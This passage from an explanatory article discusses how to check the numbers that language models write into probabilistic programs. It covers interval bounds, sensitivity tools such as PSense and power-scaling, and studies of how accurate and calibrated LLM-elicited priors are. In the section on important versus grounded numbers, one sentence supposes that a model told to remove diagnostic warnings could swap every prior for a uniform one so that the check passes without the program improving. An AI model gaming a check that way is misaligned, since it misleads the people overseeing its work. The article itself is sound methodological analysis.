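Robust Bayesian analysis avoids that decision by computing the posterior for every prior in a set and reporting the lowest and highest results. The theory of *imprecise probability* goes further and treats the interval itself as the statement of belief. In the injury example, the answer after one loss would be "between 1.2% and 54.3%", with no claim about where in that interval the probability lies. If the true numbers are within their ranges and the program is otherwise right, the correct posterior is within the interval.

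This approach may produce an interval too wide to use. The injury rate starts between 1% and 20%. After three losses, the probability of injury is between 1.7% and 96.4%, a wider interval than before the first match. It is this wide because the overseer doesn't know how strongly a loss indicates injury. A coach deciding whether to rest the athlete learns almost nothing from it.

Knowing which values are likely to occur together can narrow the interval. The corner that gives 54.3% assumes that injuries are both very common and very severe. If one athlete in five pulls a muscle, most of those injuries are probably mild. If such an injury raises the chance of losing only to 0.7, that corner gives 46.7% and the verdict doesn't change. An overseer can exclude implausible combinations from the set, but has to justify each exclusion.

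Computing the interval also takes care, because working out the range of each term separately can give impossible values. Over the ranges above, the probability of being injured and losing lies between 0.006 and 0.19. If the overseer works out a separate range for each term in the total probability of losing, the total appears to lie between 0.166 and 0.685. Dividing the first range by the second gives a "probability" between 0.009 and 1.14, because the injury rate can then be high in the numerator and low in the denominator at the same time.

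*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses intervals to compute provably correct bounds on the posterior, even for programs with unlimited recursion. In one example, a pedestrian lost on a long road, up to 3 km from home, walks random distances of up to 1 km in either direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km. Two standard inference methods give clearly different answers for where the walk began. The bounds rule out one answer and are consistent with the other.

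Such a guarantee can show that a sampler has gone wrong on the program as written, with its limits of 3 km and 1 km, but not whether those limits are right. The formal language behind the method also allows an interval wherever a constant could stand, so an overseer could in principle enter 0.5 to 0.9 for the injury multiplier and get bounds that cover every value in between. Beutner and colleagues warn that their tool works poorly on programs with many random variables, because the number of possible paths through the program grows exponentially.

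### Tools that analyse the code

*PSense* (Huang, Wang and Misailovic, 2018) automates the search for sensitive numbers. The tool finds the constants in a program's distributions and observations and adds an unknown error, `eps`, to each in turn, so `flip(0.5)` becomes `flip(0.5+eps)`. It then derives an exact formula for how much the program's answer changes as a function of `eps`.

In their introductory example, three fair coins are tossed and at least two land heads. The probability that the first coin landed heads is then 75%. If that coin's probability of heads is actually 0.5 + eps, the answer moves by 3|eps|/(4(1 + eps)). For errors within ±0.05, the largest shift is 3.95 percentage points, when the coin's probability of heads is 0.45. The tool can also compute the largest error that keeps the shift within a limit the user chooses. An overseer would find this second calculation more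 useful, because they could then ask a question about the world instead of the code, such as whether the true injury rate could be as high as 17%.

Huang and colleagues tested PSense on 66 programs, some from a textbook of hand-written models of human thought. Among other things, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions with and without the error. With a ten-minute limit, the tool derived this gap for 142 of 168 prior constants in programs with only discrete variables, but for 38 of 138 in programs with continuous ones. The sports programs use bell curves for strength, which are continuous, so they belong to the harder group.

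PSense calls its analysis "global", meaning that the error in one number can be of any size. The method could in principle vary several numbers together, but according to the paper, the algebra would probably be too hard for current solvers if all of them varied. PSense therefore has the same limitation as the methods in the first three rows of the table.

Five years later, *AquaSense* (Zhou, Huang and Misailovic) replaced the exact algebra with a grid. It cuts each continuous variable into small intervals, so that difficult integrals become sums. It handled all 45 constants in 12 test programs, while PSense handled 11 of the 45. For 31 of the 34 continuous constants, it was accurate to within 5% or had a negligible absolute error. However, the grid grows quickly with the number of variables. At ten intervals per variable, three variables produce 1,000 cells and ten produce ten billion. AquaSense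 also changes only one constant at a time.

Moosbrugger and colleagues' method gives exact slopes for programs with unbounded loops, but the language they describe has no statement for conditioning on evidence. As described, it cannot express a question such as "given that the athlete lost, was there an injury?"

### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Some methods need only one run of the program, because an overseer can reweight its samples instead of drawing new ones. At an injury rate of 0.05, 325 of 1,000 athletes lose, and 40 of the losers are injured. To see what a rate of 0.10 would give, the overseer counts each injured loser 0.10/0.05 = 2 times and each healthy one 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 times. The weighted counts are 80 and 270, so the posterior is 80/350, or 22.9%. Running the program again with a rate of 0.10 gives the same answer, apart from sampling error. This method is called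 *importance sampling*, and the factors 2 and 0.947 are *importance weights*.

*Power-scaling* applies this idea to all the priors at once. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power α close to 1. Values above 1 make the prior stronger, and values below 1 make it weaker. For a sampled value θ with prior density p(θ), the importance weight is

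w = p(θ)^α / p(θ) = p(θ)^(α − 1)

The likelihood cancels because it is the same before and after the change. The estimate of any quantity is then its weighted average over the existing samples. Replacing p(θ) with the likelihood of the data gives weights that make the data count for more or less, which is like adding or removing observations.

Power-scaling a bell curve keeps its mean and divides its standard deviation by √α. As α rises from 0.8 to 1.25, the standard deviation for an athlete's strength, originally 20, falls from 22.4 to 17.9. For a yes-or-no event, power-scaling raises the odds to the power α. Over the same range of α, the injury rate falls from 8.7% to 2.5%, and the posterior after one loss falls from 20.2% to 6.3%.

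To turn this into an automatic warning, Kallioinen and colleagues measure how fast the distance grows between the cumulative distributions of the original and reweighted posteriors each time α doubles. They treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard bell curve, a value of 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. They also smooth the largest weights with a method that flags unreliable estimates.

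They compute the measure once for the prior and once for the likelihood and read the two together:

- If only the likelihood matters, the data dominate. Default priors aim for this result.
- If both matter, the prior and the data may disagree.
- If the prior matters and the likelihood matters much less, the data contain little information about that quantity.

Their example of the last case resembles the injury rate. A researcher believes that an event happens to about one person in 1,000, observes 100 people, and sees no cases. A hundred people are too few to test that belief, so the choice of prior largely determines the answer. A story about four athletes in three matches contains even less information about how often athletes get hurt.

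A test on real data used a regression to predict body fat from thirteen measurements, such as age, weight and wrist size. Every coefficient had the same prior, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which looked reasonable in preliminary checks. The diagnostic flagged only the wrist coefficient, with a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrist size varies far less than abdomen size, so the same prior was loose for the abdomen coefficient but tight for the wrist coefficient. After the priors were adjusted to the scale of each measurement, the wrist coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86. The original estimates showed no sign of the problem, and a language model that writes the same round number for every effect could make the same mistake.

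The method only strengthens or weakens priors, so it can't move a prior's mean from 50 to 60 while keeping the rest of the prior the same. It also leaves uniform distributions unchanged, since a constant raised to a power is still a constant. A `flip(0.5)` that a language model wrote as a default would therefore show no sensitivity. When priors are layered, the overseer should scale only some of them. In the canoe program, for example, that means scaling the prior for an athlete's group but not the prior for strength within the group.

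Another problem with the likelihood half of the diagnostic is that programs like those of the Model Synthesis Architecture condition on plain facts, such as Kay beating Avery. The likelihood is therefore 1 in every run that rejection sampling keeps, and raising it to any power leaves it at 1. The weights never change, so in every story the data would appear hardly to matter. To use this half of the diagnostic, the overseer has to rewrite each match result as a probability that depends on strength and injury.

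*Robustness, model checking and latent Gaussian models* (2023) describes a related shortcut that handles other kinds of small change. It computes the slope of a conclusion with respect to any number as the covariance, over posterior samples, between the conclusion and the rate at which the logarithm of the program's joint probability changes with that number. One set of samples can thus give slopes for many numbers. For the injury rate after one loss, the covariance gives a slope of 2.27, the same as the direct calculation.

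### Constants without a distribution

These shortcuts don't work for many supplied numbers. The multiplier 0.7 in Kay's story has no distribution, so there is nothing to raise to a power. PSense looks for constants inside distributions and observations, so it would miss one that appears only in ordinary arithmetic. Reweighting fails too, because a program with a multiplier of 0.72 could not have produced a run with a multiplier of exactly 0.7.

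The overseer can rerun the program with other values, or turn the constant into a random variable and then rerun it. For example, the multiplier could come from a bell curve with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. The 0.1 is also a supplied number, this time from the overseer.

The change also alters what the program reports. Suppose the injury rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.20. After one loss, the program gives 2.6% if the rate is fixed at 0.01 and 40% if it is fixed at 0.20. If the program draws the rate at random, it gives a single answer, 23.8%, which averages over both rates and hides the difference. The average gives slightly more weight to 0.20, because a loss is more likely at that rate. To see how much the answer depends on the rate, the overseer has to record the rate drawn in each run and compare the answers at different rates.

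### Sampling noise

When the true posterior is near one half, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 2.2 points, so an overseer can't reliably distinguish a real shift of less than about 4.5 points from noise. Detecting a shift of one point would take about 20,000 accepted samples for each version of the program.

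Huang and colleagues saw this problem when they compared their exact results with sampling. They changed each constant by 10% and ran 1,000 simulations in WebPPL, the language of the Model Synthesis Architecture. For the simplest measure, the shift in the average answer, 35 of 86 estimates were more than two standard errors from the exact value. About 5% would be that far away by chance, so the sampler's error bars were also too narrow.

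Using the same random draws in both runs removes much of the noise from the comparison. For each simulated athlete, the overseer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the athlete as injured if it is below the injury rate. When the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.06, only athletes whose number lies between those rates change status, about ten in every 1,000. The random variation from the other athletes is the same in both runs, so it cancels. With rejection sampling, the overseer must store the draws for each attempted run. Otherwise, once one version accepts an attempt that the other rejects, the two no longer use matching draws.

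Reweighting also cancels the random noise that the compared estimates share, but only for moderate changes. Suppose the overseer has 1,000 losing athletes from a program with an injury rate of 0.01 and wants the answer for 0.20. About 26 of them are injured, and reweighting counts each of these 20 times. The estimate of 40% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, about three times that of a fresh run with 1,000 accepted samples.

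### Who sets the ranges

Every method so far needs someone to decide how far the numbers may vary, and that decision can determine the result. In the injury example, varying each number by 10% in either direction, as in the comparison above, gives a posterior between 9% and 16% after one loss. The wider ranges at the start of this section gave 1.2% to 54.3%. AquaSense takes its ranges from the user or from a built-in rule, and neither depends on how much is known about shoulder injuries.

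Which number seems most important also depends on the ranges. After three losses, the injury rate accounted for 52% of the variance when its range was 0.01 to 0.20. With a range of 0.03 to 0.08, it accounted for 10%, the smallest share of the three numbers. If a range is too narrow, an overseer may therefore overlook the number that most needs checking.

The overseer can ask the language model for a low and a high value with each number. This takes little effort and works for any quantity the model can describe, but the range comes from the same training text and tendencies as the number. A model that writes 0.05 for every rare event may also write "0.02 to 0.10" for every one. How often such ranges contain the true value has to be tested separately.

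The model's *token probabilities* are another source. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. When it writes the 5 in 0.05, it may have given 1 or 2 nearly the same probability, but the finished program contains only the 5.

Garg, Geh and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, put this information back into the code. A model writes an ordinary Python program, and they keep the next-token probabilities for its digits and operators. Each of these tokens becomes a random variable, so one program represents many similar ones, which can be sampled without calling the model again. In one example, a class of 200 students forms three groups, and the smallest has 10 fewer students than each of the others. The model wrote (200 − 10)/3, and resampling the digits produced the correct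 (200 − 20)/3.

They tested the method on school mathematics problems with three sizes of Qwen2.5 Coder. With one program from the model and five resampled versions, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.8% for the largest model and from 24.9% to 28.5% for the smallest. So when the model had written a wrong digit, the right one was sometimes among the alternatives. However, these tests used a verifier to score the candidates, and no verifier exists for an injury rate in an invented story.

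The spread of the digits isn't a sound range for a real quantity either. Garg and colleagues resample one token at a time and assume that later tokens don't depend on it. If the first 0 after the decimal point in 0.05 becomes a 9, the 5 stays, and the rate becomes 0.95. The model would probably never have written that number in full, but the method treats it as closer to 0.05 than 0.049 is, because only one digit differs. Computing the probability of a whole multi-token component is computationally hard in general, so they restrict the method to components that fit in a single token.

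Even exact probabilities for complete numbers would describe only what the model tends to write, and they would depend on the preceding text. If the prompt contains worked examples with an injury rate of 0.05, or the model has already written "rare" in its prose, the model may put nearly all its probability on 0.05. The range would then be very narrow without any new evidence about injuries.

Outside data can give a range that doesn't depend on the model. For instance, injury records from several sports might show rates between one in 500 and one in 50 per match, and the overseer could use those as the ends of the range. The range could still be wrong, because a clinic counts only the athletes who come in, and professionals who train every day may get hurt more or less often than office workers at a summer fair. But the overseer knows where the range came from and can argue about whether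 it fits.

### Important numbers and grounded numbers

Sensitivity analysis can identify the numbers that matter to a conclusion, but it can't distinguish a grounded number from an arbitrary one. For example, two programs might both use an injury rate of 0.05. A researcher took the rate in the first program from ten years of competition records, while a language model invented the rate in the second. If the rest of the code and the ranges are the same, both programs will give the same slopes, flip points, variance shares and power-scaling results, because these don't depend on where the rate came from.

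The overseer doesn't always need that distinction. If a verdict holds for every defensible combination of values, it doesn't matter that the model made up the numbers. In other cases, the analysis shows which number to investigate first, but the evidence for that number has to come from elsewhere.

Treating low sensitivity as a goal can do harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest changing priors and testing again until the sensitivity is acceptable. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against tuning priors until the diagnostic warnings stop, and their advice fits programs written by language models better. A language model that had to remove the warnings could replace every prior with a uniform one. Power-scaling can't test uniform priors, so the program would pass without becoming more accurate.

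Varying the numbers also leaves the program's structure unchanged, and errors in the structure can be just as large. The injury example gives every healthy athlete the same 0.3 probability of losing. Suppose instead that half of them are weak and lose half their matches, while the other half are strong and lose one in ten. The average is still 0.3, so the posterior after one loss is still 12.3%. After three losses, however, it is 30% instead of 50%, because a run of losses now also suggests that the athlete is weak. An overseer who varied only the original 0.3 would find that 0.40 gives nearly the same 30% after three losses, but it would give 9.5% after one loss instead of 12.3%.

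## How accurate the supplied numbers are where the truth is known

Sensitivity analysis does not show whether an injury rate was measured or invented. Researchers have tested whether language models tend to write grounded numbers by asking them for quantities already measured or estimated and scoring the answers.

These tests cover three questions, illustrated here with the multiplier of 0.7 for a pulled shoulder muscle. The *direction* is right if the injury makes athletes weaker, as any multiplier below 1 implies. The *central value* is right if injured athletes pull at about 70% of full strength. The *stated uncertainty* is right if about 95% of a model's 95% ranges contain the truth. The evidence so far is good for direction, though it comes from easy cases. Central values are usually better than knowing nothing, but often no better than a handful of real observations. The stated ranges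 are mostly too narrow, and in one large test they were far too narrow.

### Direction

In *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus for priors on regression coefficients. A coefficient is the change in the outcome associated with a one-unit change in a variable. One regression predicted heart disease in 303 patients from six variables, including age, sex and cholesterol. The other predicted the strength of 1,030 concrete samples from their curing time and seven ingredients. The prompt described the variables and asked for two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one more cautious.

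In the moderately informative sets, all three models gave every coefficient the same sign as the data. For example, their priors implied more heart disease in men than in women, and weaker concrete with more water. In the cautious sets, ChatGPT and Gemini centred their priors on zero, which leaves out the direction they had given correctly in the moderately informative sets.

These are textbook associations from two public data sets, so the test was easy. It still covers a basic requirement, because a program with the wrong sign would count an injury as an advantage.

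### Eighty published networks

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of central values. It took eighty Bayesian networks from bnRep, a public collection drawn from academic papers, kept the variables and the arrows between them, and had eight language models fill in the probabilities. For the injury example, this would mean estimating how often athletes are injured, how often injured athletes lose and how often healthy ones lose.

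Nafar and colleagues asked models for probabilities in two ways. The first way was to ask a separate question for each state of a variable. If a shoulder can be sound, sore or torn, the model might answer 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 1.2, so dividing each by 1.2 gives a distribution of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. The second way was to ask for the whole distribution in one answer. This takes fewer queries, but each number can influence the ones that follow it. Asking state by state gave the lower median error for seven of the eight models.

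The measure of error was *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If p is the reference distribution and q is the model's, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

Each term compares the two probabilities of one state and is weighted by the reference probability. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is in bits because the logarithm is base 2. The scores for some possible guesses when the true injury rate is 0.05 are as follows.

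| Guessed injury rate | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1.04 |

A guess of exactly zero would make the divergence infinite, so Nafar and colleagues first add 0.00000001 to every probability. The last row includes this adjustment.

The score for a whole network is the sum of the divergences of all its distributions, each weighted by how often its conditions occur. Only 5% of athletes in the injury example are injured, so an error about injured athletes barely changes the score. Suppose a model writes 0.6 instead of 0.8 for an injured athlete's chance of losing. The network's score gets worse by only 0.007 bits, but the computed probability that an athlete is injured after three losses falls from 50% to 30%. A network can therefore score well overall and still mislead an overseer who asks about an unusual case.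 Nafar and colleagues also averaged the divergences with equal weights and found the same overall trends.

They compared the models with several baselines:

- random numbers
- equal probabilities for every state
- the model's answers when the variables' names had been swapped at random, so that it might have to estimate the chance of a long construction time given lung cancer
- the model's answers without any explanation of the variables
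- the probabilities the model assigned to the words for each state, such as "true", in place of a written number

Assigning equal probabilities was the hardest baseline to beat. All five models without extended reasoning beat it with both ways of asking, although the evidence was weak for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their ordinary counterparts. The word probabilities did worse than random numbers.

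With the variable names swapped, the models did only slightly better than random numbers. A model that gave the same probability to every question would have scored about the same with either set of names, so the answers must depend on what the variables mean.

But that dependence could be crude. When the true rate is 0.05, any guess between about one in a million and one half beats equal probabilities. A model that recognised rare events and wrote 0.05 for all of them would also beat them. If the true rate were one in a thousand, its guess of 0.05 would diverge from the truth by 0.07 bits, compared with 0.99 for equal probabilities. Beating this baseline shows that models can tell rare events from common ones, but not that they can tell a rate of 5% from one of 0.1%.

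The reference values are also only published estimates. The bnRep collection labels each network's probabilities by origin: data, established knowledge, experts, a mixture of these, or artificial numbers made for testing. A close match may therefore be a match to an expert's guess. It may also occur because the language model memorized the network during training, which Nafar and colleagues couldn't rule out because the collection is public.

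### Adding the model's answer to data

Nafar and colleagues then treated the model's answers as priors and updated them with data. Their method turns the model's distribution into *pseudocounts*, or imaginary observations. If the model gives state i the probability qᵢ, and cᵢ real observations fall in that state, the combined estimate is

pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ) / (α + total number of real observations)

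The number α sets how many observations the model's estimate counts as. If the model estimates an injury rate of 0.05 and α is 20, its estimate counts as 20 imaginary athletes, one of them injured. An overseer who watches 30 real athletes and sees three injuries would estimate the rate as (1 + 3)/(20 + 30), or 8%. With α at 200, the same data would give 5.7%.

The test used between three and 10,000 samples from each reference network. Priors from GPT-4o consistently gave a lower divergence than equal priors. Combined with three samples, they also beat estimates from 30 samples with no prior. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best.

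The comparison with 30 samples is less impressive than it looks. An event that happens not to occur in 30 samples gets an estimate of zero, and such zeros greatly increase the divergence. Even a poor prior would avoid them. Nafar and colleagues also set α to one divided by the number of samples, so with 30 samples the model's estimate counted as one thirtieth of an observation. It had almost no effect on distributions with plenty of data. It mattered mainly where a combination of conditions never came up, because with no observations the formula returns qᵢ whatever the value of α. So the main finding is that, where there are no observations, using a model's number is better than splitting the probability equally.

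A second test, which used networks to classify cases in nine real data sets, gave GPT-4o's priors much more weight. With ten training examples and a network structure learned from the full data, adding the priors raised the average macro F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) from 0.63 to 0.70. GPT-4o's numbers without any data scored 0.57, not far above the 0.50 for random guessing.

In one of the nine data sets, the task was to classify members of the US House of Representatives by party from their votes in 1984. GPT-4o's numbers alone scored 0.24, compared with 0.52 for random guessing, while DeepSeek-V3's numbers scored 0.93 on the same structure. A score that far below chance suggests that some of GPT-4o's probabilities linked votes to the wrong party, although putting nearly everyone in the same party would also give a low score.

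### How many observations a number is worth

Measured population figures are a more reliable reference than published networks. An early study, *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), asked language models for the distribution of December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, then counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict better than those distributions did. In many cases it needed two, the minimum for calculating a spread.

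Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *OpenEstimate*, using 178 statistics from three sources: Glassdoor job postings, PitchBook records of company funding, and NHANES, a US health survey. A typical item is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers chose the conditions at random so that the answer was unlikely to be in a model's training data. The model gave a probability distribution for the true value, and the researchers compared the accuracy of its mean with that of an estimate from a few randomly drawn people, jobs or companies.

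The table shows how often the central value from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than that estimate.

| Source | Against 5 samples | Against 10 | Against 20 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company funding | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health survey | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

For job postings, five real examples usually gave a better estimate than the model. For health, the model was about as accurate as a sample of 10 to 20 people. The funding row hardly changes, probably because a few huge deals make the average of even 30 companies unreliable. When Renda and colleagues compared average errors instead, most models were no better than five real examples, and some were much worse.

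The model's priors were still useful as a starting point. With the same samples, o4-mini's prior led to a more accurate estimate than a flat prior in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the source and the number of samples.

Five samples are enough to learn quite a lot about an average weight, but very little about how often a rare event happens. If 5% of athletes get injured, there is a 77% chance that a group of five includes no injuries. An overseer who started from a flat prior and saw five healthy athletes would estimate the injury rate as 1 in 7, or 14%, and any guess below 14% would be closer to the truth. For a rare event, making a guess "worth five samples" again requires little more than knowing that the event is rare.

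Renda and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, the model that wrote the published sports programs. Their score covers both the centre and the width of a distribution, and lower is better. Llama's score was 4.6 times that of five samples for job postings, 2.8 times for health and 1.1 times for company funding. For o4-mini, the figures were 2.4, 1.2 and 1.0. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the weaker models in this test. Only one smaller Llama model did worse, and it had misread the units.

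### Model size, reasoning effort and web search

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. Nine could reason at length before answering, and most of these were run at low, medium and high effort. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true value, and the share of questions without a usable answer.

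| Model | Error, low effort | Error, high effort | No usable answer, low effort | No usable answer, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 6% | 24% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89% | 78% | 23% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 25% |

Larger models did much better. Half of Haiku's answers had errors of about 90% or more. An error of 90% means the answer was either a tenth of the true value or nearly twice it. Opus's answers were typically within 25% of the true value.

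Hobor and colleagues found no trend in accuracy with reasoning effort across all the reasoning models. GPT-5.2 improved between low and medium effort but hardly at all after that. DeepSeek-Reasoner looks best at low effort only because it used up its text allowance before answering and left 89% of the questions blank. The few it did answer were apparently easier. Renda and colleagues varied reasoning effort, the prompt and the answer format, and none of these changes mattered much.

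In a small experiment, Hobor and colleagues let models search the web while answering 25 questions from each data set. Their methods section lists six models, but the results cover only four. Overall, searching made the answers worse. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four, but that improvement wasn't statistically significant.

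The choice of questions may explain part of this. Hobor and colleagues asked for figures that don't appear word for word in published sources, so a search may turn up a similar figure for a different group of people. Their experiment doesn't rule out that a search for a published injury rate would work better.

The models' errors were also partly systematic. On questions from the health survey, the median answer was 18% while the median true value was 40%, so the models tended to treat common conditions as rare. Renda and colleagues tested earlier models on different questions, some from the same survey, and found that estimates were too high more often than too low. An overseer therefore can't fix the numbers by moving them all in one direction.

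### The stated ranges

Hobor and colleagues asked for a 95% range with every estimate. Depending on the model and effort level, 9% to 44% of these ranges contained the true value. Larger models did better here too, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 43% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. At higher effort the ranges were wider relative to the estimates, but they didn't contain the true value significantly more often.

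Hobor and colleagues used *conformal prediction* to measure how much wider the ranges should have been. For questions with known answers, they divided each error by the width of the model's range, then found the multiple that would have covered 95% of the errors. It was typically between 2 and 5. The new range extends that many widths on each side of the estimate, so by the paper's formula it is four to ten times as wide as the original, although the paper describes this as an expansion of two to five times.

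Suppose a model gives an injury rate of 0.05 with a range of 0.02 to 0.10, which is 0.08 wide. Adding twice that width to 0.05 puts the upper end at 0.21, and adding five times the width puts it at 0.45. In the injury example, the verdict after one loss changes at a rate of 0.273. The original range is entirely below that rate, so "probably not injured" looks safe. The verdict still holds with a multiple of 2, but with a multiple of 5 the range includes rates that would change it. Finding out which multiple applies to injury rates requires a set of injury rates with known answers.

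Renda and colleagues found a milder problem in two of the same sources. For job postings and the health survey, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the mean of the best models' distributions, compared with about 95% for a well-calibrated bell curve. For company funding, it took three standard deviations to cover 80%.

The wording of the questions may account for some of the gap between the two studies. Hobor and colleagues' example question asks for a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that usually covers only sampling error, which for 5,000 people and a result of 40% is about 1.4 percentage points either way. A model that gave this kind of interval would look far too confident if its estimate was off by ten points. Renda and colleagues told the models to express their uncertainty about the population figure. The two studies also used different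 models and questions, so comparing them can't show whether the wording mattered, but an overseer who asks for a range should say what it should cover.

Even if all the ranges were too narrow, they could still be useful if they were wider for the less accurate numbers, because the overseer could check the numbers with the widest ranges first. Renda and colleagues found that uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy in the health data, but not reliably so for jobs or company funding, so a narrow range is a poor reason to skip a number.

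Letting the model choose how cautious its priors should be doesn't solve the problem. In the heart disease test, Riegler and colleagues asked each model to weight the two sets of priors it had proposed. All three gave 60% or 65% to the moderately informative set, but Claude's and Gemini's cautious sets agreed better with the data. For concrete, these two models' moderately informative priors were better. ChatGPT's moderately informative priors for concrete were far too narrow, and its cautious ones were so wide that they were nearly useless.

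For the heart disease model, ChatGPT and Claude both proposed a bell curve with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.3 as the prior for the difference in log-odds between men and women. ChatGPT worked from published odds ratios of 1.8 to 2.5. Claude started from the claim that men have about twice the risk and took the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. Both derivations were reasonable, but the difference in the data was larger, and both priors were too narrow to cover it well.

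Part of the discrepancy may come from Claude's conversion. Doubling the risk doubles the odds only when a disease is rare, and 46% of these patients had heart disease. If the risk were 30% for women and 60% for men, the odds ratio would be 3.5 and its logarithm 1.25. The patients were also much more likely to have heart disease than the general population, so the data may not be a fair test of the models' estimates for that population. But an analyst would have used the priors on these patients, and the stated uncertainty didn't allow for the difference. Both models cited some of the same literature, so their agreement on 0.7 adds little independent support.

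How confident a model's answer is may depend more on the model than on the question. Selby and colleagues asked several models for distributions over 25 proportions, in fields from healthcare to marketing. The Llama models gave wide distributions and the GPT models gave narrower ones, with no clear pattern by field. Mistral 7B occasionally gave distributions as narrow as if they were based on more than a thousand cases.

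### From measured quantities to a pulled muscle

The injury rate of 0.05 is the kind of number these tests cover, a percentage like those in the health survey. If the model's error were 23%, the median for Claude Opus 4.5, the true rate would be roughly between 0.04 and 0.065. An error of that size wouldn't change the verdict after one loss, but after three losses the verdict changes at 0.0501, so even this accuracy wouldn't be enough. The error could also be larger, since half of the errors exceed the median and Llama 3.1 70B is an older model.

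The multiplier of 0.7 is further from anything in the tests. The test results apply most easily to its direction, since a pulled shoulder muscle clearly makes it harder to pull a rope. Other directions in the sports programs are less certain. The canoe program assumes that strong athletes are more likely to try hard, but a strong athlete might also take it easy against a weak opponent. The correct signs for cholesterol and cement don't show whether that assumption is right.

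The central value is harder to judge because "a pulled shoulder muscle" doesn't define one quantity. The loss of strength depends on how bad the injury is, how long ago it happened and what the athlete is doing. An average would still exist for some defined group of injuries, but a model may have read many descriptions of injured athletes struggling in tug-of-war and very few measurements of how hard they pulled. When it estimates the average weight of people with diabetes, by contrast, it can start from well-known figures for weight and adjust them.

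The closest evidence on effect sizes comes from psychology. Selby and colleagues compared models' answers with those of six psychology researchers, whom an earlier study had asked about typical small-to-medium effects in their own specialities. Effects were measured in Cohen's δ, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Most models' answers centred on 0.2 to 0.25, and GPT-4's on about 0.5. Textbooks conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Telling the models to answer as experts in different subfields made no noticeable difference. The models may have repeated the textbook convention, and a multiplier of 0.7 for a noticeable injury could come from a similar habit.

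Another difference is that researchers in these tests asked for each quantity directly, whereas in the sports programs the model wrote 0.7 in the middle of its code, after reading worked examples that contained numbers. Nafar and colleagues found that asking for an answer without any reasoning didn't change their overall results, so the lack of deliberation may not matter much. The worked examples could matter more, but none of these studies tested their effect on the numbers.

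The multiplier is a bare constant, so the program includes no uncertainty about it. If an overseer asks the model for a range afterwards, the results above suggest that the range will probably be too narrow. The overseer can't apply the conformal correction directly, because it requires true values for similar quantities, and Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 of these for each model and subject.

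Errors in these numbers matter more when the contest is close. In the earlier contest, an injured athlete of strength 70 narrowly lost to an opponent who pulled 50, and raising the multiplier by about 2%, to 0.715, changes the result. No model in these tests was typically accurate to within 2%, even for quantities that governments measure every year. Against an opponent who pulls 65, the injured athlete loses with any multiplier below about 0.93, so a rough guess is good enough.

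A more relevant test would use injuries whose effects sports medicine researchers have measured, such as the loss of grip strength after a wrist sprain or of sprint speed after a hamstring strain. A tester could give a model a short story about each injury, have it write the program, and compare its multipliers with the measurements. If the multipliers followed the measured losses, there would be some reason to trust the 0.7 for the shoulder. But if they stayed near 0.7 for mild and severe injuries alike, the model would be using 0.7 as a default.

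## Correcting the numbers with data

Enough evidence can correct a default such as 0.7. How much an overseer needs depends on the method, and the least demanding method uses general knowledge instead of a data set.

### Running a program without its evidence

A *prior predictive check* runs a program without its observations and compares the simulated results with what people know about the subject. *Transforming Probabilistic Programs for Model Checking* (Bernstein, Vákár and Wing, 2020) describes it as a test of whether a model matches the modeller's knowledge. In WebPPL, the language of the sports programs, an overseer only has to delete the lines that condition on the story and run the rest.

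This is harder in other languages. A program in Stan, a widely used statistical language, gives a formula for the joint probability of all its quantities, not a sequence of random draws. Modellers therefore usually write a second program by hand to simulate from the first, and a mistake in the second program makes the check misleading. Bernstein and colleagues built a tool that derives the simulator from the original code, or reports that it can't.

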